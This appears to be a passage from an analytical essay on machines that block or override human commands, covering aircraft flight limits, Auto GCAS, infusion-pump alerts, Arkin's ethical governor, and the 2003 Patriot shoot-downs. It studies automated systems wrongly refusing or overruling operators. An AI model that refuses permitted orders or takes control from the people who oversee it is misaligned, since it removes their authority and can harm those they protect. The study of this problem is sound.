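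In the A330 the best method was to pull the stick all the way back and let the computers hold the aircraft at its limit. With the landing gear and flaps down, the aircraft regained its starting height in 5.3 seconds, compared with 7.8 seconds when the pilot raised the nose at the gentler rate that airlines normally taught. In the 777 a fast pull did not always help. With the gear and flaps down, it brought the aircraft back to its starting height sooner than a gentler pull, but the aircraft lost 67 feet instead of 50.

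The pilots achieved more consistent results in the Airbus and reached their targets faster. They still preferred the Boeing's soft limits, because the designers might not have foreseen every situation. Rogers acknowledged that this preference was subjective. The committee's ideal was hard limits that a pilot could cancel by pressing a switch.

Three or four pilots are too few to settle the question, and the results could be biased in both directions. All three who flew the A330 had considerable experience of the similar A320, but none was qualified on the 777. This may explain some of the Airbus's advantage. The union also had a long-standing interest in pilots' authority. IFALPA, its international counterpart, takes the same position in *Crew Awareness of Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path Energy*, which calls for pilots to be able to override or disengage such systems instantly.

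Rogers also found that no US airline with these Airbus aircraft had thought it prudent to follow the manufacturer's advice to pull the stick fully back. The tests support Airbus's argument for hard limits, but pilots could not benefit from those limits while their airlines taught them to fly as if the protection were not there. United changed its procedure as a result of the tests.

Some limits that pilots cannot exceed have little to do with safety. Rogers reported that at least one airline had limited the engines of its A319s to 22,000 pounds of thrust each, although the aircraft was certified for 23,500. Airlines set such limits to save fuel and make engines last longer. A pilot caught in a sudden downdraught could not get the extra thrust, despite being responsible for the flight. On the MD-90, by contrast, pilots could get emergency thrust by pushing the throttles past a stop. Billings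 worried about designers taking ultimate command, but the A319 limit came from the pilot's own employer.

### A takeover at the last instant

Experience in service can also change a hard limit. The designers of the F-16 fighter had not predicted that it could get stuck in a deep stall, and its flight computers did not give the pilot enough control to escape. According to Rogers, the pilot's only option was to eject, until the F-16 got a manual override.

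The F-16 now also has a system that can take control from the pilot. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with Lockheed Martin. It is meant to prevent pilots from flying working aircraft into the ground, the most common cause of deaths and aircraft losses in fighters. The system uses GPS and a digital terrain map to predict collisions, starts a recovery at the last instant, and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot does not have to do anything, but can override it.

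The Air Force began installing the system on its F-16s in 2013, and AFRL says it entered service on the F-35 in 2019. Air & Space Forces Magazine described how the system saved an allied pilot who had lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre. It detected an imminent crash and rolled the aircraft upright. The magazine counted four pilots saved in total. A later Lockheed Martin count, reproduced by Defence Blog, was ten pilots and nine F-16s, and the total may well have risen since.

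Accident reports leave out the crashes that Auto GCAS prevents. These rescues are relatively easy to identify, because the system activates only when a crash is nearly certain if nobody acts. But a count of rescues does not show how often the system takes over when it shouldn't, or how much harm that does.

Several features make this takeover less of a bind than the block at Bilbao:

- Pilot and machine almost always want the same thing, since hardly any pilot means to hit the ground. The takeover serves the pilot's intention, as Inagaki said of blocking the accelerator in a car park.
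- Because the system waits until the last instant, a pilot who was aware of the danger would normally have pulled up already. It therefore seldom has to overrule a deliberate decision.
- It takes control only briefly, so a mistaken takeover may cost the pilot a manoeuvre but not the rest of the flight.
- An unconscious pilot cannot use authority anyway, and nobody could reasonably blame one for failing to override.

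The override matters most in the remaining cases, where the pilot is alert and the machine is wrong. Its value depends on whether the pilot can recognise the error and react in time. A sudden climb would also be more dangerous with other aircraft close above.

Rogers had this danger in mind when he objected to a similar system that Airbus was considering for a planned airliner for 600 to 800 passengers. The system would automatically fly the recovery after a ground-proximity warning. Rogers called it "unconscionable" to let a machine do this in response to a possibly false warning if the pilot could not override it. He knew of many false warnings at high altitude, where airliners were circling one above another and an instrument that measures height above the ground had locked on to another aircraft. An automatic climb could then have caused a collision. The case for an automatic takeover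 therefore depends on sensor quality and what else is nearby, as well as how little time the pilot has.

### What an override log can show

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, whereas a log records what they did. Many hospital infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate, keep such logs and have both soft and hard dose limits. If a nurse enters a dose above a soft limit, the pump gives an alert, but the nurse can confirm the dose anyway. Above a hard limit, the nurse has to enter a different dose.

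A hospital can easily calculate the share of alerts that nurses override, but that share doesn't show whether they overrode the right ones. In the invented veto example, operators who override too readily override about 34% of the blocks. Perfect operators, who override every wrong block and no right one, would also override about 34%, but they would leave blocked 3.8 dangerous commands per 1,000 that the first group lets through. To find out whether nurses' overrides were right, a hospital would have to review individual doses. The rate of reordering in the Philadelphia prescribing trial was ambiguous for the same reason.

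The log shows no overrides of hard limits, because nurses cannot override them. A nurse who corrects a typing error and one who reluctantly gives a patient too little of a drug both appear to have complied. On many pumps, a nurse can also avoid the limits by setting a flow rate without selecting a drug from the pump's list, and the alert log would miss this too.

### Rejecting, accepting and working around

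In *Pilot Opinions on High Level Flight Deck Automation Issues* (Tenney, Rogers and Pew, 1995), 132 pilots of the A320, 747-400 and MD-11 generally liked their automation and wanted more of it. They saw more promise in machines that shared a task with the pilot than in machines that did all of it. Woods had predicted that people who could only accept or reject a machine's answers might start rejecting all of them or give up deciding, but airline pilots' survey answers do not fit either outcome very well.

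Kappenberger and Stepniczka, in *HMIAC*, surveyed 74 airline pilots online in 2010, nearly all of them German. More than 90% trusted their cockpit systems, although most had at some point seen a false instrument reading or an inappropriate warning. In unexpected or critical situations, nearly 90% said they mostly trusted their own assessment, and fewer than 70% said they relied on information from the systems. As Billings would have hoped, the pilots relied on the machine in ordinary conditions and on their own judgement when something seemed wrong.

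But these pilots were describing how they thought they would behave. About half said they did not yet understand some features of their aircraft. About 81% of Airbus pilots and 66% of Boeing pilots feared that so much automation would leave them with less practice. Some may therefore have had more confidence in their judgement than ability to act on it.

Both habits that Woods described appear to some extent in service. The US airlines that ignored Airbus's full-stick procedure refused to rely on a protection that worked, though this was company policy, not a habit of individual pilots. At the other extreme, 13% of the pilots in the Australian survey believed that the flight management computer held all the information they needed for a safe flight. The Bureau of Air Safety Investigation disagreed, because these computers often left out terrain and minimum safe altitudes.

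Workarounds seem to be more common than either habit, at least where the system makes them possible. The user Woods imagined received a finished answer, but the airline pilots could change the data entered into the computer, and the nuclear workers could change how they used the procedure. Both groups kept some real control by hiding it from the machine or from their managers. This made responsibility harder to trace, because the official record showed a system working normally.

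Operators have few ways to use such tricks against a hard limit that relies on its own sensors, so Woods's prediction may be more accurate there, but none of these surveys tested it. The surveys are also most likely to miss passive acceptance, because an operator who no longer questions a machine's decisions has no workaround to report and leaves no override in the log.

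## Soldiers supervising weapons that can block their commands

Pilots and drivers normally give commands to keep everybody alive, whereas a soldier who orders a weapon to fire means to destroy something. People can die if the weapon wrongly blocks the order and leaves comrades undefended, or if it carries out one it should have blocked and hits civilians. The soldier also answers to military discipline and the law of war, under which killing the wrong people can be a crime.

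### Blocks in use

Armies already use simple blocks. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded radio signal to an aircraft, and friendly aircraft reply automatically. On the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, a valid encrypted reply keeps the computer from classifying an aircraft as an enemy missile. The lack of a reply is ambiguous, because neither an enemy missile nor a friendly aircraft with failed equipment will reply.

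A no-fire area is a zone on the map, for example around a hospital, that troops may not fire into without permission from the headquarters that set it. There is usually an exception for self-defence. Software can compare a requested target's coordinates with the zone and flag or stop the request. It checks only location, so it cannot protect a field hospital that has moved out of the zone.

With some rifle sights, the shooter marks a target and pulls the trigger, and a computer holds the shot until the barrel is lined up to hit. This reduces stray bullets but does not protect a person the shooter has wrongly targeted.

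### Two designs for a weapon that refuses

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed something more ambitious, an "ethical governor" that checks whether an attack would be lawful. It works through a series of tests:

1. The robot's sensors must identify the target with more certainty than a threshold set for the mission.
2. No prohibition may apply. One prohibition, for instance, is true if the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark.
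3. At least one of the mission's rules of engagement must require the robot to fire. Permission alone is not enough.
4. The governor looks for the weapon and firing position that would destroy the target with the least other damage. If even that is too much for the target's importance, it refuses.

The governor mainly restrains a robot's own decisions, but it also blocks an operator who wants to fire when it has refused. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, described an override that follows a simple logical rule:

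final permission to fire = governor's permission XOR operator's override

XOR means exactly one of the two is true, so an override reverses the governor's decision. One operator can stop an attack instantly, but firing against the governor's decision requires two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior.

Arkin and colleagues thought it might be wiser to leave out the override to fire, so that the system could only err by not firing. That error is safe for a robot on its own, which has no life to defend, but less safe for a robot that guards a patrol.

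An experimenter tested the prototype by playing the part of a user planning two missions. One recreated a 2006 incident in which Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery. The other recreated a helicopter attack in which the crew shot three men planting a bomb and was then told to kill the one who was wounded. In both, the software displayed the relevant duties and prohibitions. The test showed that the software could retrieve the right rules, but not that a robot could recognise a wounded man or that soldiers would behave better with the software's advice.

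Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, considered Arkin's governor too complicated and error-prone. The governor holds fire unless a rule requires an attack, so gaps in its rules tend to make it block attacks it should allow. Galliott and Scholz's "minimally-just" weapon carries out the order unless it detects an unexpected protected symbol, such as a red cross, a protected site or a sign of surrender. Because this list is short, the weapon tends to allow attacks it should block, such as one on a family sheltering in an unmarked house.

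The weapon responds only to "unexpected" red crosses, so it ignores one that planners already know about and have decided is false. This gives planners a kind of override that the soldier who launches the weapon may not have.

An enemy could paint red crosses on its trucks. Galliott and Scholz replied that this would be illegal, and that checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross could expose the trick. They also considered camouflage that fools image-recognition software. One team had altered stop signs so that software read every one as a speed limit, but another team, using software that first had to find the sign in the scene, had no errors with the same signs. Galliott and Scholz acknowledged that this needed more research. Road signs are a weak test, because an enemy who could make a vehicle immune to attack would try much harder than researchers do. The first soldiers to meet such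 a vehicle would suffer the consequences before any planner could update the list.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. These are the closest well-documented military cases, although the Patriot did not block its crews' commands. It recommended attacks or carried them out, and the crews' task was to stop the mistaken ones.

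In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) drew on more than 35 years of working with the Patriot missile system as an engineering psychologist. The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower, where there are often many friendly aircraft.

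#### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Its criteria were broad because they were meant to cover such missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent met them.

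The aircraft did not answer the IFF signal, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not show. The battery had no codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, wrote that Patriot operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The two figures may describe different modes of operation, but the one-minute figure is the better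 guide here because it comes from the British inquiry, which examined this case directly. Even a minute was of limited use because the crew had so little other information to check.

The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the crew's training. It found that the crew had complied with the rules. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

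#### The F-18

Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. This gave crews a crude way to block the computers, which could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

It failed when radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so one fired once the launchers were ready. The missile searched for a target with its own seeker and found a US Navy F-18.

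An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after launch. Hawley called this an obvious case of hindsight bias and thought the reprimand unwarranted, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The board was right that operators could abort a missile in flight, but the order itself was the clearer mistake. The system made that mistake easy because the same action could both prepare a launcher and fire it.

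#### More control for the crews, then less

The Patriot did well at its main task. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, found that batteries had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, certainly succeeding against eight and probably against the ninth. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. When real threats are that rare, a system with even a tiny error rate can kill friendly crews. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported that two of 11 Patriot engagements, or 18%, were friendly-fire incidents.

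The board blamed unreliable identification friend or foe (IFF), poor information sharing and largely automatic operation, and recommended more operator control. Authority alone would not have been enough, because operators also needed the skills to use it. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said operators' skills in tracking the wider air picture had atrophied after 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles.

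After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force's immediate response was to bar Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley judged that this had in effect taken the Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can ask for permission. A crew waiting for permission as a missile came down would have had a duty to protect the troops below but no authority to fire. Iraq fired no more missiles for the Patriot to intercept, so nobody found out what harm the restriction would have done.

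### What the law requires

Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be protected. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of these duties as customary law.

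"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, so the law already takes some account of ability. This standard could create a duty to use blocks. If a weapon can reliably recognise a hospital, a commander who switches that function off may struggle to show that he or she did everything feasible.

To convict someone of a war crime, prosecutors must usually prove a guilty state of mind. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, so an honest mistake does not qualify, even a careless one. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in some cases, and national military law can punish negligence or disobedience. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but charged nobody with a war crime, because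 it found that they had not known the building was a hospital.

Commanders can also be guilty of crimes that their subordinates commit. They are liable if they knew or should have known of the crimes and did not take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. This applies only to commanders with effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes. Courts look at the power commanders actually had, whatever their rank.

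#### Effective control over a machine

The test was made for a different relationship and does not transfer well to a soldier who is held responsible for a machine, although its emphasis on real power makes it attractive to such a soldier.

A machine cannot form an intention, so it cannot commit the underlying crime that command responsibility requires. Nobody can punish it either, so the superior's duty to punish, which is half the test, cannot apply. The soldier at the console is usually the person who gave the command, and courts judge such a person as a direct participant. A lack of effective control defeats a charge of command responsibility, but it is not a general defence to other charges. If a wrong block leads to the deaths of comrades, the soldier's own side may have committed no war crime.

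Investigators can still usefully ask the question behind the test, which is whether the soldier had the material ability to prevent the outcome, given the time, information and controls available. Military law could adopt this as a standard for discipline. It would protect a soldier whose weapon blocked a command to fire, and would not count an override as a means of preventing the outcome if nobody had time to use it.

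The existing doctrine applies more naturally to the officers above the soldier. Devitt (2022), a philosopher who works on military AI, cited Miller's argument that human control of a weapon should mean the control commanders need to meet their duty to prevent violations. That could include limits on where and for how long a weapon operates, which commanders can set in advance, when they have time to think.

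#### Rules for autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, the 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires them to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If an autonomous weapon cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended, it must stop or seek further input from the operator. The directive thus restricts the weapon's own attacks, but does not settle whether a soldier must be able to override a weapon that blocks a command.

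Broad wording may change little in practice. Air-defence systems had operated for about 20 years under a similar requirement for "positive human control", which Hawley said nobody had clearly defined. Officials would declare it met even if it meant little more than "having a warm body" at the console. The newer terms are also disputed. Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and called for an update.

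International rules are at an earlier stage. In September 2026 a UN expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument, "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch called the group's final report significantly watered down, but counted a record number of states in favour of negotiating binding rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross also wanted a new protocol, and argued in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that such weapons were already spreading.

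In November governments decided to start drafting rules. The work may be slow, since the expert group's chair had said earlier in the year that even non-binding elements were hard to agree on (Al-Monitor, 2026). The group's draft at that time called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" for weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. If a weapon can refuse a human's order, that phrase could be used to argue for or against letting a soldier override the refusal. An override gives the soldier more control, but a block on attacking a hospital may carry out the considered judgment of the people who set the limit.

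The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with the AI company Anthropic is about a supplier's limits on use, not about weapons that can block a soldier's command. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a designation Anthropic challenged in court. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, from the think tank cep, uses the dispute to argue that safeguards can also make armies more effective, because targeting errors waste resources.

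### Four outcomes

Suppose a soldier supervises an armed robot guarding a patrol. The robot fires only on the soldier's command, and blocks the command if it detects a protected person or place. At first the soldier has no override.

#### The robot rightly refuses

If a soldier orders a robot to fire on a vehicle and the robot identifies it as an ambulance and blocks the command, the robot, and through it the people who set its limits, had the final say. If the soldier made an honest mistake, retraining is probably enough. A soldier who knew the vehicle was an ambulance could be charged with attempting a war crime, because only the robot prevented the attack.

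A blocked command may also affect the soldier's superiors. If a log shows that a soldier has repeatedly ordered attacks on protected targets, a commander who disregards it will find it hard to claim ignorance of a later crime. There is no settled rule for how many blocked commands amount to a warning, or for what to do if nobody can establish whether the blocks were right.

#### The robot wrongly refuses, and comrades die

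An enemy vehicle approaches displaying a false red cross. The soldier recognises the trick, but the robot will not fire, and the vehicle's crew kills members of the patrol. The soldier was responsible for protecting them but had no authority to use the robot to do so. The enemy may have committed a war crime by misusing the emblem. The soldier has not committed one, and could hardly be charged over the robot's failure to fire.

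Superiors can still ask about earlier choices, such as why the soldier relied on the robot or placed it there. The Patriot reprimand shows that such questions can lead to discipline. The officers who approved the limit might face an inquiry, but criminal charges are unlikely if they followed the normal process. In the United States, the families would struggle to sue anyone. Supreme Court decisions generally bar claims against the government for deaths in the course of military service, and protect contractors that built equipment to government-approved specifications, unless the contractors concealed known dangers.

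It is also unclear how a hard block fits with self-defence. Under American rules of engagement, commanders have the right and obligation to defend their units, and they can usually fire into a no-fire area to do so. A robot without an override would block that fire unless its designers had included an exception.

#### The robot fails to refuse, and civilians die

If a soldier mistakes a family's car for an enemy vehicle and the robot fires as ordered, the soldier still had authority over the attack and the duty to verify the target. A war-crimes charge at the ICC would probably fail without proof that the soldier intended the harm or knew it would occur. Discipline for negligence is more likely, as happened after the 2015 US airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz.

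The soldier will probably say that the weapon would have refused if something had been wrong. The strength of that excuse depends on what the Army taught. Galliott and Scholz's weapon refuses to attack only what is on a short list. An unmarked car is not on that list, so the lack of a refusal is no evidence that the car is military. If trainers let soldiers believe otherwise, the trainers and commanders share the fault. Courts have not yet decided how far a soldier may rely on an automated check when doing "everything feasible".

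#### The soldier overrides a refusal, and civilians die

If the robot has an override that needs a superior's approval, the soldier and the superior might use it to attack a vehicle whose occupants turn out to be civilians. Both had the authority to override the robot, and the warning on the screen makes the case against them much stronger. If the warning read "ambulance" and they had no reason to doubt it, a prosecutor could use it to show that they knew what they were attacking. The superior could be liable for approving the attack.

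But a soldier who knows that the weapon blocked a command may not know whether the block was right. In the hypothetical veto example, about a third of blocks were wrong, and a soldier who had seen that many errors might honestly believe this was another. The ICC requires intent and knowledge, so it might acquit, while a court that accepts recklessness might convict on the same facts.

Arkin and colleagues said that an override turns the robot into an extension of the soldier, so the operators must accept all responsibility. That is too harsh if the operators had learned to distrust the robot because of its frequent mistakes, because the people who left those mistakes uncorrected helped to cause the mistaken override.

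### One soldier and many weapons

Armies may want one soldier to supervise many robots. The soldier would then have authority over more weapons but less ability to exercise it. Suppose each robot blocks two commands an hour and the soldier needs one minute to check each blocked command. With one robot, the checks take two minutes an hour. With 30, they take the whole hour even if no two commands are blocked at the same time, and in a battle many would be.

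A soldier in that position has to accept or override most refusals without examining them. Woods predicted both habits in people who can only accept or reject a machine's answers. Hard blocks become easier to justify, since nobody could examine each shot anyway. But robots with the same software may all make the same mistake. One false red cross could disarm 30 weapons at once, even though 30 soldiers might have disagreed about it.

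Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, reviewed research on people who supervise drone swarms, mainly in disaster response. He warned that unless organisations assign responsibility explicitly, blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system. He also thought operators could remain formally responsible while losing the practical conditions they need to interrupt the system or disagree with it.

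Unlike a platoon commander, a soldier supervising 30 robots does not lead people who can notice an error, object to an order or explain what they saw. Courts may still be tempted to treat the soldier as a commander because the roles look similar. The officer who chose the ratio of robots to soldiers may have had more control over the outcome than the soldier on duty, so an inquiry should begin with the officer's decision.

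### Do blocks improve soldiers' conduct?

Weapons that can block commands could prevent some crimes. Galliott and Scholz pointed to incidents such as a missile hitting a Red Cross facility and a guided bomb striking a bridge as a passenger train arrived. A weapon that recognised the Red Cross symbol or the train could have turned away. A block could also help a soldier resist pressure to obey an unlawful order, like the helicopter pilot told to kill the wounded man, because it is easier to tell a superior that the weapon will not fire than to refuse alone.

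Cummings, then an assistant professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, feared that computers would weaken people's sense of responsibility. She argued that an interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from their actions. Physical distance and treating the computer as a legitimate authority both contribute to this. She cited an experiment in which 39 of 40 participants followed incorrect automated directions although they could have checked them.

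That experiment concerned machines that give people instructions. A blocking weapon could have a subtler effect, because the soldier still chooses the target but may think the weapon would have blocked a wrong choice. Cummings presented the moral buffer as a possibility, and most of her evidence came from outside the military, so her work is a good reason to test blocking weapons with soldiers but not yet to reject them.

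She also cited a flight-simulator study in which people who had to justify their strategies and results blindly followed the automation less often and performed better overall. This complicates the case for relieving soldiers of responsibility, because soldiers may check more carefully if they expect to explain their decisions. But the study supports only asking for that explanation, not punishing soldiers for outcomes they could not prevent.

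Devitt was more concerned about the soldiers. People often attribute unlawful killings to "bad apples", who mean to do wrong, or "mad apples", who have lost the ability to decide. She added "cooked apples", good soldiers whom the military puts in situations where they cannot decide well. In her account, people deserve blame only if they understood the situation, were able to intervene and were free to decide. Poor information excuses them unless they kept themselves uninformed.

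Devitt predicted that society would punish operators anyway. The Patriot cases give mixed support, since one inquiry recommended a reprimand and the other found that the crew had followed the rules. She also warned of moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something that violates one's conscience. Liability rules cannot prevent this, because a soldier who watched comrades die when a weapon wrongly blocked a command might suffer it even after an inquiry found the soldier blameless.

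She nevertheless thought that AI could help protect civilians. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) goes further in playing down the novelty of the problem, describing AI as the latest step in a long process, from artillery to guided weapons, that has distanced those who use force from its consequences without changing the moral structure of war. That may be true of weapons that extend a soldier's reach, but artillery could never block a command to fire because its assessment of the target differed from the soldier's.

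Blocks are easiest to justify when they are narrow and cover only things that soldiers almost never have a lawful reason to attack. Such a block usually does what its operator would want, as automatic ground collision avoidance does in a fighter jet. Even narrow blocks need exceptions, because a hospital can lose its legal protection if the enemy fights from it. Wider blocks based on weighing military importance against civilian deaths would more often overrule a soldier's considered decision, and their errors would be harder to prove.

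### Testing the remedies

Arkin and colleagues' design assigns responsibility for each limit to the people who write the rules of engagement and those who translate the rules into code. Developers must accept responsibility for a constraint before anyone can use it. This could have helped in the Tornado case, because a named officer responsible for the missile-classification criteria would have had a reason to ask whether worldwide criteria suited Iraq. Britain has similarly made a named company responsible for how each self-driving car drives. The responsible person needs the authority and budget to change the limit, or the blame will move from the soldier to a junior programmer.

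Showing soldiers why the weapon blocked a command makes them better able to judge the block. Arkin and colleagues' screen lists each rule that an attack would break, with an explanation that can include the relevant law. Nobody could read much of that in ten seconds, or even a minute. A short message such as "red cross on roof" would be more useful, because the soldier could look at the roof. After 2003, the Army tried to build similar judgment by teaching Patriot crews how to question the computer's classifications. Hawley still found the training too short, and similar errors recurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

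Explaining a refusal also increases the soldier's legal exposure. A soldier who overrides an unexplained refusal can say that it looked like a fault, but one who has read "red cross on roof" has to explain why the message was wrong. This is fair if the message is reliable and the soldier had time to check it. If most such messages are false, the display helps prosecutors more than soldiers.

Requiring two people for an override may make each feel less responsible. Cummings cited research showing this effect in groups and suggested involving as few people as possible in a decision. A second person may catch a mistake, but each may also assume the other has checked. Arkin and colleagues would also require the operator to formally accept responsibility for an override, but doing so would not give the soldier more time or information.

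Logs are the most practical of these measures. The weapon Galliott and Scholz propose would record each refusal for later review, and Arkin and colleagues propose reporting overrides immediately to military lawyers and international authorities. The Defense Science Board often had too little data to establish exactly what had gone wrong in 2003, so better records could have helped the crews as well as the investigators.

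A log can also be misleading. Longo warned that traceability requirements may demonstrate control only on paper. A record that a soldier had an override and did not use it makes the soldier look at fault unless it also shows what was on the screen, how many other alerts were waiting and how many seconds remained. The military should keep those details for every refusal, including those that soldiers accept, since otherwise it will examine only the ones that end badly. Somebody outside the unit should hold the records, because the officers who set the weapon's limits may have as much to hide as the soldier.
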